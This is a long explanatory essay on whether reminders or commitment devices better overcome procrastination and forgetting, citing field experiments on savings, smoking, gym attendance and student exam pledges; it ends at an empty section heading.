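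After 100 days, the share of patients who had arranged a check-up was about 10% higher in the groups with a deadline, as one would expect if patients without a deadline put off phoning and then forgot for good. Altmann and colleagues found similar patterns among patients they expected to respond quickly and those they expected to respond slowly, which suggests that the daily rate didn't fall simply because the keenest patients phoned first. Their model includes forgetting but not present bias. The experiment therefore supports the forgetting part of Ericson's model, but it doesn't show that forgetting and present bias interact as that model predicts.

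Another experiment, described in Harvard Business Review's *To keep people from procrastinating, don’t give them a deadline* (2022), points the other way. Maroš Servátka and three other researchers invited 3,276 people to take a short online survey in return for a $10 donation to charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The group with no deadline returned the most surveys and did so fastest, though naive procrastinators with unlimited time should have done the worst. Perhaps people took the lack of a deadline to mean "now" and a month to mean that there was no hurry. If so, the wording of a request can matter more than forgetting or present bias, at least for a task this quick.

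The model also covers only tasks that people do once. Someone who takes a pill every day can't make up for today's dose by taking two tomorrow, so each dose is more like a separate task with a deadline a few hours away, and a person reminded at breakfast can't delay for long. Expected reminders are presumably most likely to do harm for tasks that people can put off much longer, such as filling in a pension form with no deadline.

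Finally, Ericson assumes that no other commitment device is available, either because nobody could enforce one or because it would be too much trouble. If the sophisticated Owen had a nearly perfect memory and could bind himself to switch today, the opportunity would be worth 5 to him instead of 2.86. He should be willing to pay up to 2.14 for such a device, and once he had it, reminders could no longer lead him to put off switching. Fear of forgetting is a poor substitute because he may actually forget. With a ρ of 0.8, he has a 29% chance of never switching. The assumption makes no difference for a naive Owen, who wouldn't pay for a commitment device.

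### Do expected reminders backfire in practice?

The most direct test comes from Mexico. In *Why Small Firms Fail to Adopt Profitable Opportunities*, Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2024) built on Ericson's model and worked with a company that processes card payments for small businesses. The company offered most of the 33,978 businesses in the trial a lower fee, worth about 3% of profits to the typical firm. To accept, the owner had to fill in an online form, which most of those surveyed said took one to five minutes.

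Some owners got no reminder, some got a surprise reminder on the seventh day, and some got the same reminder after the first email had told them which day to expect it. Announcing the reminder did not make owners less likely to accept on the first day, as it should have if they were worried about forgetting. Gertler and colleagues conclude that the owners were overconfident about their memory.

By the eighth day, the owners who had expected the reminder were the most likely to have accepted.

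| | No reminder | Surprise reminder | Announced reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 25.4% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Deadline on day eight | 25.6% | 29.8% | 31.8% |

The announcement helped, but in the model a promised reminder shouldn't bring in more people than a surprise one unless it also makes the offer seem better. Gertler and colleagues think it did so by building trust, because the company said it would write on a certain day and then did. In a survey, 39% of owners who had expected the reminder said it changed how valuable they thought the offer was, compared with 23% of those who had not. The announcement also made the most difference to owners who generally distrust advertised offers. *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?* (2025), a newer version of the paper, keeps this explanation.

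The trial doesn't refute Ericson's reasoning. A promised reminder can only remove a fear of forgetting if people have one, and these owners seem to have had very little. Larger firms also showed few signs of present bias, since the deadline had no effect on them. But the deadline made smaller firms about 8% more likely to accept, and announcing the reminder helped them about as much as it helped the larger ones. The harm can appear only if people both procrastinate and worry about forgetting, which may be uncommon because people often overrate their memory.

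Reminders that people choose for themselves may cause delay in a different way. In one of Fernandes's experiments, 242 students listed ten tasks they planned to do in the next two weeks, said what reminder they might use for five of them, and then scheduled all ten. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they plan their time scheduled the five tasks with reminders earlier than the other five, while students who scored low scheduled them later.

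Fernandes suggests that naming a reminder can feel like a first step, which lets people stop thinking about the task. In a further experiment, students who had thought about how they would carry out their tasks scheduled them earlier when they had named reminders, while those who had barely thought about it scheduled them later. This mechanism differs from Ericson's because it doesn't require people to fear forgetting.

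Two weeks after the first of these experiments, 123 of the students reported which tasks they had done. They had finished 70.7% of the tasks with reminders and 69.1% of those without. Tasks that students scheduled later were less likely to get done, so naming reminders may have led the weak planners to finish slightly fewer tasks. If so, the strong planners finished enough additional tasks with reminders to roughly offset the difference.

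## How well do commitment devices themselves work?

A perfect commitment device would have guaranteed that the sophisticated Owen switched, but real ones are much less reliable. In field experiments, offering people a commitment device usually improves the average result, but often most of those who accept one break their commitment anyway and lose any money they staked on it. So a reminder could be much less reliable than Ulysses's ropes and still compare well with real commitment devices.

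### Savings, cigarettes and data entry

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a small bank in the Philippines on a new kind of savings account. Savers chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw anything until they reached it, except in an emergency such as a stay in hospital. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one (4%). Of the 710 customers who were offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one.

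After a year, people offered the locked account had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That was 82% of their starting savings, and the average includes the majority who turned the account down. A marketer visited a third group and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. The average gain over this group was only 288 pesos and could have been due to chance. But people offered the locked account were about 6 percentage points more likely than this group to have raised their savings by more than a fifth.

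The lock stopped people from taking money out but did little to get them to put more in. Half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 people who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. The bank also offered to make the deposits by automatic transfer, but only two customers signed up, partly because many rarely used their other accounts.

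*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a commitment device that tied smokers' own money to quitting. The same bank offered smokers an account that they could pay into for six months but not withdraw from. After six months, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

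A year after the offer, when no money depended on the result, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. Smokers who had been offered the account were between 3 and 6 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third. This is a large effect for an offer that only one smoker in nine accepted. But two-thirds of those who accepted failed the six-month test, and 15 of the 29 who passed it failed the surprise test.

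Most of these smokers also had a collector visit them every week for the deposit. When the bank left out the collector, only 4% took the account. One woman who quit thought the visits had helped by reminding her. Giné and colleagues can't separate the effect of the stake from that of the visits, so the weekly reminder may explain part of this hard commitment's success. Other smokers received a wallet-sized card with a picture, such as a blackened lung, to remind them of the health risks. The cards had no detectable effect, and a year later fewer than half of those interviewed remembered their card and knew where it was.

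The strongest results come from the Indian data-entry workers described earlier, who could set themselves a daily target and accept half pay if they missed it. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan report in *Self-Control at Work* that these contracts increased output as much as an 18% rise in the piece rate would have. The year-long experiment was fairly small, with 102 employees according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. Workers also worked harder as payday approached, and Kaur and colleagues found that this effect was strongly correlated with the effect of the contracts, as one would expect if the contracts were correcting for present bias.

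### Deadlines

Deadlines are the commitment devices most relevant to starting a task, because they affect when people do the work. People bind themselves only when they set their own deadlines, but imposed deadlines can still show whether the constraint works.

In the model of Altmann and colleagues, a deadline can only hurt someone with a perfect memory and no present bias, because it rules out later days when the task might have been easier. A deadline helps only if it prevents a larger loss from forgetting or procrastination.

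The best-known evidence for deadlines comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). Ariely and Wertenbroch let 51 MBA students choose their own coursework deadlines, and 37 chose binding ones. In another study, people had three weeks to proofread three texts, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day a text was late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them, some could set their own, and some had only the final deadline. Those with imposed deadlines did best, while self-set deadlines helped less. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but only partially solve the problem when left to themselves.

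Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. About nine in ten of those who could set early deadlines did so, but neither kind of deadline made a significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. A slightly different version with 120 people had given much the same result the year before. The published version (2026) appeared in *Psychological Science*, the journal that published the original.

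Ariely and Wertenbroch couldn't supply their original instructions, so the two studies may differ in ways no one can now check. Their paper implies that everyone finished all three texts, whereas fewer than half did in the replication. Hyndman and Bisin point out that, under the original paper's payment rule, many participants should have owed money, but Ariely recalled no such problem. The replication was large enough to detect effects of the size first reported, but a smaller benefit is still possible. People with imposed deadlines handed in 52% of their texts, the highest rate of the three groups, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

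Two other experiments found that deadlines did harm. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) found strong demand among students for self-imposed deadlines. These were stricter than the proofreading deadlines, because students couldn't hand in a task late. Bisin and Hyndman report that students did worse with deadlines than without them. Students still left the work until shortly before the deadline, then ran out of time because they had misjudged how hard it would be. An earlier deadline may therefore only make students rush earlier.

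In the other experiment, by Burger, Charness and Lynham, people could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. The weekly quotas presumably made it harder to recover from a bad week.

The best evidence for deadlines is the dental clinic experiment described earlier, where patients only had to phone to arrange a check-up. After a week, more patients had phoned in the group with a one-week deadline than in the groups with a three-week deadline or none. After three weeks, the two deadline groups were level, and both were ahead of the group with no deadline. Because this lead lasted, the deadlines must have done more than speed up calls that patients would have made anyway. They made the most difference to the kinds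 of patients least likely to phone without a deadline.

Some of the clinic's deadlines affected patients even when no reward depended on meeting them. Altmann and colleagues suggest that these deadlines helped people to plan. But a deadline that people can miss without losing anything isn't a commitment device in the narrow sense, and is closer to a prompt with a date on it.

The clinic may have had better results because its task was small. A patient who has picked up the phone has almost finished, while someone who has started 75 hours of study can still fail at many points. Deadlines may be better at getting people to start than at getting them to finish. But the size of the task can't be the whole explanation, because the charity survey described earlier was also quick, and the group with no deadline returned the most surveys.

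### People who break their commitments

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied another Philippine bank's savings account, which restricted withdrawals and required regular deposits. Clients agreed to deposit a fixed amount every week or two and chose their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos compared with a control group, about three times as much as the offer of an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who opened one defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

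More than half of the defaults came immediately after clients opened their accounts. Most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan, which one would not expect if bad luck had caused the defaults. John suggests that many clients chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

To see why they might do that, suppose the effort of making a deposit and the things Rosa goes without to make it amount to a loss of 9 on the day, and the deposit brings her a benefit of 10 later. Her β is 0.5, so on the day the benefit will feel like 5, and she will make the deposit only if the penalty for not making it is above 4. But she thinks her β is 0.7, so she expects the benefit to feel like 7 and chooses a penalty just above 2. When the day comes, paying the penalty seems better than a net loss of 4, so she pays it and ends up worse off than she would have been without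 the contract.

She could choose a higher penalty to be safe, but she would also have to pay it if she fell ill. Say there is a one-in-four chance that something will prevent her from making the deposit. With a penalty of about 2, she expects a three-in-four chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-four chance of losing 2, so the contract seems worth 0.25 and she signs.

A sophisticated person with the same β knows that the penalty must be about 4. The contract is worth about −0.25 to them, so they refuse it. A completely naive person also refuses, because they expect to make the deposit without a penalty. The contract therefore attracts people who know they have a problem but underestimate it. In John's model, even a slight underestimate makes the contract fail.

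John's data broadly fit this explanation. Among people with similar present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to open the account. If they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. Some clients may have defaulted early because they overestimated their income, not because of present bias.

John also compares commitment devices in earlier studies. The table shows some of them.

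| Commitment | Accepted it | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on one's own weight loss | Not measured | 20% | The stake, $143 on average |
| Paying in advance for visits to a doctor | About 14% | 34% went at least once | The visits they had paid for |
| Staking money on never going 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | The stake, $58 on average |
| Accepting payments that depend on passing an alcohol test | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |

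Health studies have a particularly poor record. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024) report in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* that, in the average study, 65% of the people who staked money on their own behaviour lost it. In their own experiment in Malawi, which also tested appointments, 64% of those with only a financial commitment lost their money. The devices may still have helped, since some of those who succeeded might have failed without one. But people who misjudge their own willpower lose less with a reminder, because they forfeit no stake by ignoring it.

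The data-entry workers did much better. John notes that the researchers set large stakes, while the workers chose cautious targets. Because the workers didn't set the stakes, they couldn't make Rosa's mistake of choosing too small a penalty.

What people commit to also seems to matter. In *The Effectiveness of Commitment Devices*, Savani ran two field experiments with people trying to lose weight. The devices improved health behaviours but had mixed effects on weight. That is mildly encouraging for starting tasks, because people have more direct control over whether they start a task than over their weight. Savani also warns of "commitment overload", when people take on more commitment than is good for them.

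### What does choosing a commitment show?

The first Philippine savings experiment seemed to support the usual view that people who want a commitment device know they lack self-control. In a survey before the bank offered the account, its customers chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. Women who were impatient about money available now but patient about money six months away were 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account. For men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

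People may want a lock on their savings for other reasons, such as keeping money away from a spouse. However, Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account. Single women, though, may have wanted to keep their savings from the relatives they lived with.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested the usual interpretation with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64% when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16. Those who chose it seem to have been binding themselves, since it could not earn them more than the guaranteed $80.

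But members were also offered $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. People who want help to exercise more have no reason to accept this offer, yet between 27% and 34% did. Members who chose a contract to go more often were also more likely to choose one to go less often. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that members had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. They think many people judge the value of such contracts with a lot of random error, so some accept contracts that don't suit them.

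Carrera and colleagues measured awareness of self-control problems in another way. Someone who expects to go to the gym eight times should value a small increase in the payment per visit at eight times that increase. If they value it more highly, they presumably want the payment to make them go more often. On average, members did value the increase more highly, which suggests that they were partly aware of their problem. But this measure did not predict who would choose a commitment contract. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that members tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer of them chose contracts to go more often.

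Rosa's case helps explain why better information might have this effect. If she learned her true β, she would realise that her small penalty was useless and that a large enough one was too risky. Theory therefore predicts that few people will pay for commitment, because even many sophisticated people would rather stay flexible in case something goes wrong. Yet about a third of the drinkers in the table chose a commitment that cost them money. Carrera and colleagues suggest that mistakes about what contracts are worth may help explain why demand is higher than theory predicts.

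### Does it make people better off?

A contract can change what people do and still leave them worse off. Carrera and colleagues offered some randomly chosen gym members $80 for going at least 12 times in four weeks, and those members went 3.5 more times. But the researchers estimate that people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going for the first few weeks, then went more often than was worthwhile to avoid losing the money.

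These estimates depend on a model in which the average member has a β of 0.55 but believes it is 0.84. In that model, the contracts still bring a modest gain to society as a whole, because other people can benefit from the forfeited money. Paying everyone a small amount per visit would bring a much larger gain for the same increase in exercise. But someone else would have to fund the payments, and people wouldn't be binding themselves.

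The smoking experiment looks better on this measure. People who failed the six-month test had deposited about 280 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, so the people with the most at stake usually got their money back. Some of those who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes. Giné and colleagues also cite evidence that a failed attempt to quit can make later success more likely. They roughly estimate that getting one more person to quit costs $700, adjusted for price differences between countries. Typical estimates of the benefit to society are considerably higher.

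The savers who defaulted in John's study had gained less before they paid the penalty. So many stopped right after opening the account that few had built up any extra savings.

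## When does a reminder alone get people to act?

Reminders are easy to ignore because, unlike breaking a commitment contract, ignoring one carries no penalty. Even so, in most field experiments, reminders got some people to take a simple step, such as going to the gym or opening an app. The evidence that people go on to save more money, live more healthily or form lasting habits is much weaker.

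### Saving money

The best-known experiment on reminders is reported in *Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2016). It covered 13,560 clients of three banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who had recently opened accounts designed to hold them to a savings goal. The banks sent some randomly chosen clients a monthly reminder, by letter in Peru and by text message in the other two countries. In Bolivia and the Philippines, nobody mentioned reminders when clients signed up, so clients had no reason to wait for one before making their first deposit.

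Innovations for Poverty Action's *Featured Solution*, a brief summarising the published results, reports an average gain from reminders of 3 percentage points on a base of 55%. This seems to be the share of clients who met their savings commitment, though the brief calls it an increase in savings. The effect on how much they saved is less certain. J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders and Incentives to Save in Bolivia* reports that it was significant only at the 10% level across the three countries, which means that if reminders did nothing, chance would produce an effect that large up to one time in ten.

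According to the abstract of *Getting to the Top of Mind*, the most effective messages mentioned both the savings goal and the financial reward for reaching it. "Earn your reward!" worked about as well as "Don't lose your reward!" An extra reminder for late clients showed no sign of helping. In Bolivia, the reward was a higher interest rate and free insurance, and clients lost both if they missed a single monthly deposit. Messages that mentioned this reward raised balances there by 10%. So the most effective reminders told people about a reward they could lose under an agreement they had already made.

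That makes the experiment a poor guide to how reminders affect people who haven't committed to anything. Later trials with ordinary accounts are more useful. In Ghana, researchers sent texts to 84,399 bank clients for six or nine months and compared them with 179,104 who got none. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Text Message Reminders on Savings in Ghana* reports preliminary results that people used their accounts more often but didn't save more, because withdrawals rose along with deposits. Among clients who had not been using their accounts, 7.2% of those who got texts made a transaction, compared with 6.7% of the others. A message such as "Don't forget to save" may have reminded some of them that they had money to spend.

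### Going to the gym

Gym visits are easy to measure because members scan a card at the door. *Experimental evidence of limited attention at the gym* (Habla and Muller, 2021) studied 2,463 people with annual memberships at a Swedish health club. For three months, half of them got a short weekly email encouraging them to come. The day varied, and members didn't know when the emails would start or stop.

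Visits rose by 13%, or about one and a half extra visits per person over the three months. Class attendance rose by 19% and other visits by 11%, though the difference between these figures could be due to chance. The 13% estimate includes a correction because the members who got the emails had, by chance, been going slightly less often than the others beforehand. Without that correction, the increase is about 7% and only marginally significant.

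Members could book classes up to a week ahead, and they cancelled or failed to use 42% of their bookings. More than four-fifths of these cancellations came on the day of the class. The emails seem to have increased bookings, though the estimate is imprecise. They didn't clearly change the share of bookings that people cancelled. This is consistent with reminders doing more for people who have forgotten about exercise than for people who have thought about that day's class and no longer want to go. It isn't a strict test, because the emails didn't mention the specific class someone had booked.

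An earlier experiment at the University of Bologna's gym shows more clearly how quickly people respond. For *Effective Reminders*, Calzolari and Nardotto sent regular email reminders to 89 gym users, who became about 6.5 percentage points more likely to visit on the day of a reminder. The estimated effect on the following day was negative, perhaps because some people went a day early, but this could also be due to chance.

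Over a whole month, the emails added about 1.6 visits, or roughly a quarter, for people who had been going less often than average. For all users together, the gain was only about 0.3 visits, too small to distinguish from no effect. More frequent users may just have moved their visits to the days when an email arrived. Habla and Muller also found a larger effect among people who went less often (16%, against 8% for the rest), but that difference could also be due to chance.

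### Who responds?

Calzolari and Nardotto explain their results with a model in which someone goes to the gym only if it comes to mind and also seems worth the effort that day. Without the part of the model that deals with habit, the chance of a visit is

λ × F(βδb)

λ (lambda) is the chance that the gym comes to mind. The later benefit of going is b, which β and δ discount in the same way as before. F is the chance that the effort of going will cost less that day than the discounted benefit. A reminder raises λ to 1, after which it gradually falls back to its usual level. F stays the same.

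Suppose Priya thinks of the gym on 60% of days and goes on half of those, or 30% of all days. A reminder raises her chance of going on a given day to 50%. Tom is just as forgetful but more present-biased, so he goes only 20% of the time when he thinks of it. A reminder raises his chance from 12% to 20%. Reminders help both of them, but they can't get either to go more often than they would with a perfect memory, which for Tom is still only 20% of days.

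In this model, a reminder does nothing for people who always have the gym in mind or who never want to go. A trial with about 30,000 credit union clients in Peru found a similar pattern. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Text Message Reminders on Savings in Peru* reports preliminary results in which texts had no effect on clients who had used their account in the past month, who presumably didn't need reminding, or on clients who hadn't used it for over six months, many of whom may have lost interest. Among the clients in between, 46% of those who got texts made a transaction, compared with 42% of similar clients who got none. Savings didn't rise in Peru either. The researchers didn't measure what clients wanted, so this explanation of who responded is a guess, but it fits the numbers well.

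Reminders might also work by making people feel bad. In *Nudging with information*, an earlier version of *Effective Reminders*, Calzolari and Nardotto (2011) argued that the emails reminded members of the membership fee. If a month's membership costs the same as eight single visits, members who have made fewer than eight haven't had their money's worth, and an email may make them feel they are wasting money. They found that reminders had a strong effect before members reached that point. The abstract of the published *Effective Reminders* mentions only limited attention as an explanation, so they may have come to put less weight on the fee.

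Habla and Muller think people might well feel guilty about an expensive membership they don't use. They point out that an email would still have to remind people of the membership before they felt guilty, so the explanation is compatible with forgetting. As with the gym alarm described earlier, the guilt would not come from the message itself.

In at least one case, a plain reminder wasn't enough. Innovations for Poverty Action describes a study in which text messages improved loan repayment only when they included the name of the borrower's loan officer. The organisation attributes this to the name making the obligation personal.

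### Catching people at the right moment

Someone who gets a text about the gym while stuck on a train can't do much about it. Phone apps can try to choose better moments, and researchers can test whether the notifications work with a micro-randomised trial, in which the app repeatedly decides at random whether to send the same person a notification. Researchers then compare what people do after a notification with what they do at similar moments without one.

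*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports a trial with 349 users of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, the app sent each user one of two kinds of message or no message. Users opened the app between 8 and 9 pm on about 13% of evenings with a message and 4% of evenings without one.

This gap of 9 percentage points had shrunk to about 7 by the following evening, because some people who got no message opened the app later. So roughly a quarter of the immediate effect seems to have come from people who would have opened the app within the day anyway.

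Opening an app is a very small task, and people may do it without doing anything else. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues tested this with 287 people who had high blood pressure (*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, 2026). Over six months, their app chose at random 187,517 times whether to send a message about exercise, a message about salt, or nothing. It adapted the exercise messages to the time of day, the weather and the user's mobility.

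The messages about salt nearly doubled app use over the next hour and more than doubled searches for low-salt foods, but users didn't record any more low-salt choices over the next 24 hours. The messages about exercise didn't increase the number of steps people took in the next hour, and the estimate makes an average increase of more than about 4% unlikely. The effect on app use is large, but it is less certain than the other results because Golbus and colleagues decided to look at app use only after the trial had begun.

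A trial that measures only the next hour could miss slower effects. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes a trial that avoided this problem by randomising whole weeks, because its designers thought busy young doctors might not respond to a single message. In the blood pressure trial, the programme as a whole got people to exercise more and eat less salt, although their blood pressure fell no further than that of people who only monitored it. The programme also included goal-setting and feedback, so the notifications may have contributed little to these changes.

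The savings trials tested timing more crudely, by sending the same kinds of message at different times of day and on different days of the week. In Peru, the timing made no difference. In Ghana, afternoon messages led to larger transactions than morning ones, but only among clients who were already using their accounts. Perhaps timing matters less for deposits because few people make one within minutes of getting a text. They may need to wait for payday or travel to the bank, and by then they may have forgotten again.

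### Naming the action

A message that names a specific action should work better than a vague one, but the evidence is mixed. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Text Message Reminders on Savings in the Philippines* describes a trial with 108,000 women who received cash benefits. Some texts ended by thanking the client and others by encouraging her to use her account. Women who had made no transaction in the past month were more likely to make one if their text ended with the encouragement.

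Most of the other variations made no difference, including reminders to save for particular expenses. In Ghana, messages about savings goals were less likely than general ones to get previously active clients to use their accounts. These trials compared so many versions that one or two were likely to look better or worse by chance. The Swedish gym's emails worked even though most were vague, such as one that told members to "drop in any time".

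People can also tie an action to a moment themselves. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y", such as "when I finish lunch on Friday, I will fill in the form". If the plan works, finishing lunch brings the form to mind and no one needs to send a message. The plan doesn't stop people from doing something else, so it is closer to a reminder than to a commitment device. However, Habla and Muller cite a suggestion that people feel guiltier about breaking an explicit plan, which would make it a soft commitment as well.

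Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, describe implementation intentions as one of the most reliable ways to help people act on their intentions. For their own study of ordinary plans, they followed 24,265 tasks that 957 people entered in a planner app over six weeks. Users completed 26% of the tasks without rescheduling them and another 23% after rescheduling at least once. They abandoned 32%, and the rest were still open at the end.

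Users completed half of the tasks that had a set time but only 23% of those they had entered for a whole day. The more specific plans may not explain this difference, because users chose which tasks to give a time and may have left it off the ones they were less keen on. There were also only 416 all-day tasks, and some of these may have been harder to finish.

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who makes a plan. Habla and Muller report that a planning exercise had no effect on gym visits in an experiment by Carrera and colleagues, who also ran the gym contracts described earlier. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* describes an attempt to replicate this with 780 gym members, some of whom chose up to 14 dates and times for visits over two weeks. The paper notes that a plan can change the timing of visits without changing their number.

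In Calzolari and Nardotto's model, a plan raises λ at the chosen moment but does not change F. Tom may plan to go to the gym at six on Tuesday, remember the plan at six, and still decide that he is too tired. A plan helps someone more if they only need to remember to fill in a form, because they are willing to do it whenever they think of it.

### Repeating the message

Members of the Swedish gym may have noticed the reminders less as time went on. The recorded share of emails opened fell from 46% in the first week to 36% in the last. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could detect an opened email only if it loaded a picture. But opening the emails may not have mattered much. Members who hadn't opened a test email that the gym sent everyone before the experiment responded to the reminders as strongly as those who had, perhaps because seeing the gym's name in their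 inbox was enough.

People's behavior after a reminder changed less over time. The effect of the Drink Less notifications did not change significantly over 30 days. In Bologna, a reminder raised the chance of a visit by about 8 percentage points during people's first two memberships in the experiment and 6 points during later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Sending two or three reminders in a week was not clearly better or worse than sending one. In the Philippines, the later trial found no effect in the first month and a small one after that.

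The results from Bolivia are less reassuring. Halfway through the year, the bank began to text only clients who hadn't yet made that month's deposit. Most clients therefore got fewer messages than planned, but the reminders seemed to work just as well. Karlan and colleagues suggest that the first few messages may have produced most of the effect before clients began "tuning out", though they couldn't test this. J-PAL also mentions preliminary results from the following year suggesting that the effect may fade.

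None of these trials sent people more than about one message a day on average, so they can't show how people respond to a phone that buzzes every ten minutes or to an AI system that asks for approval throughout the working day.

Some health apps use software that learns when to send messages. A common method is the contextual bandit, a program that tries different messages in different circumstances, records how people respond, and gradually sends more of whatever gets the best response. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that repeated messages can become a burden or lose their effect. When someone doesn't respond, the program may also have no way to distinguish being busy from having given up on the app.

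According to the review, the program is also often set up to encourage some short-term behaviour that may not lead to better health. In the blood pressure trial, for example, a program that aimed to increase app use would have learned to keep sending messages about salt, even though people recorded no healthier choices after getting them.

### Costs, and what happens when the messages stop

Reminders cost almost nothing to send, but they take up people's attention. By the end of the Swedish experiment, 9% of the members who got the emails had unsubscribed. That is a rough measure of annoyance, since others may have stayed on the list and deleted every email. Habla and Muller mention distraction and annoyance as possible drawbacks and cite *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert's paper on a charity fundraising experiment. People who unsubscribe because of useless reminders also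 miss later ones that might have helped.

Reminders can discourage people too. In Romania, Andrieş and Walker (2022) found that text messages led people who had set savings goals to save less, especially if their goals were high. They suggest that the messages drew attention to goals that people could not realistically reach.

A person who relies on someone else's reminders also depends on the sender's interests. Habla and Muller point out that a gym may not want its members to come more often, because extra visits raise its costs without bringing in more money in the short run. This may be one reason the Swedish gym had not already been sending weekly reminders.

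A one-off task needs only one reminder that works. But if each reminder works for only a day or so, people who are trying to exercise or save regularly may need a new reminder each time, unless they form a habit.

At the Swedish gym, members who had received the emails still made 12% more visits during the three months after the emails stopped. Habla and Muller take this as a sign of habit, but the estimate is less reliable than the one for the experiment. Part of the increase comes from a single week when the gym sent everyone a newsletter, and the members who had been getting reminders seemed to respond to it more. Those members were also no more likely than the others to renew their memberships. In Bologna, there was some evidence of a habit, but the effect was smaller after the emails stopped.

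Savings trials have produced mixed results on whether the effect of reminders lasts. In Peru, people who had received texts were still more likely to use their accounts six months after the last one, while in Ghana the effect didn't last. A much larger exercise study also suggests that lasting habits are uncommon. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that researchers tried 54 four-week programmes on more than 61,000 American gym members. Weekly visits rose by 9% to 27% in 45% of the programmes, but only 8% still had a measurable effect afterwards. The programmes combined reminders with rewards, and the best one paid people a little for coming back after a missed workout, so even adding money rarely produced a habit.

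People who lose their reminders could in principle end up worse off than if they had never had them. Calzolari and Nardotto mention an experiment in which people were paid to exercise, and those who already exercised regularly cut back once the payments ended. They found no such drop when the reminder emails in their own study stopped.

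## What happens when reminders and commitments are tested against each other?

Most of the trials in gyms and banks compared a reminder with no reminder, or a commitment device with no device. Comparing the two sets of results is risky, because saving money in the Philippines and going to a Swedish gym are very different tasks. A few experiments make a fairer comparison by giving some people a reminder and others in the same population a commitment. The commitments have generally done better, but several of the most successful ones also included reminders.

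### A pledge to take the exams

In 2013, 392 students enrolled in a business degree at a German university. The degree should take seven semesters, but few students finish that quickly. Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk (2019), in *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance*, randomly divided the students into three groups and sent each to a separate lecture hall in the first week. All three groups heard the same advice to take the exams the official study plan recommends for each semester.

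The first group got nothing more. The second also got two letters each semester, one shortly before students had to sign up for exams and one several weeks before the exams began. The third got similar letters and, at the lecture, could also sign a pledge to follow the plan. They were told, aloud and in writing, that breaking it would have no consequences. All 115 who came to the lecture signed.

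In the first semester, students in the pledge group signed up for, took and passed more exams, while the letters alone had no effect. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Commitments, Reminders and Academic Performance* (2017), the pledge group took 11% more exams than the group without letters and passed 13% more, with the same average grades. The gains were largest in the two exams with the hardest mathematics.

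Brade, Himmler and colleagues (2024), in *Helping Students to Succeed*, followed the same students for six years.

| | No letters | Letters only | Pledge and letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated within five years | 57% | 63% | 72% |
| Dropped out within six years | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Average semesters to a degree, fastest 60% of each group | 8.55 | 8.43 | 8.13 |

The pledge group's 15-point lead in graduation rate over the group without letters is unlikely to be due to chance. It shrank to 11 points a year later, as some slower students in the other group finished. The 6-point lead of the students who only got letters could easily be due to chance, and so could all the differences in dropout rates.

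The gap between 72% and 63% is not strong evidence that the pledge worked better than letters alone, because each group had only about 130 students. A rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would appear about one time in seven even if the pledge added nothing. The pledge looks better when measured by credits earned. Over the first seven semesters, pledge students earned about 2.4 more credits per semester than students without letters, while those who only got letters earned about 0.7 more. These figures come from the same students, though, so they are not independent confirmation.

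### Why a promise might work when a letter doesn't

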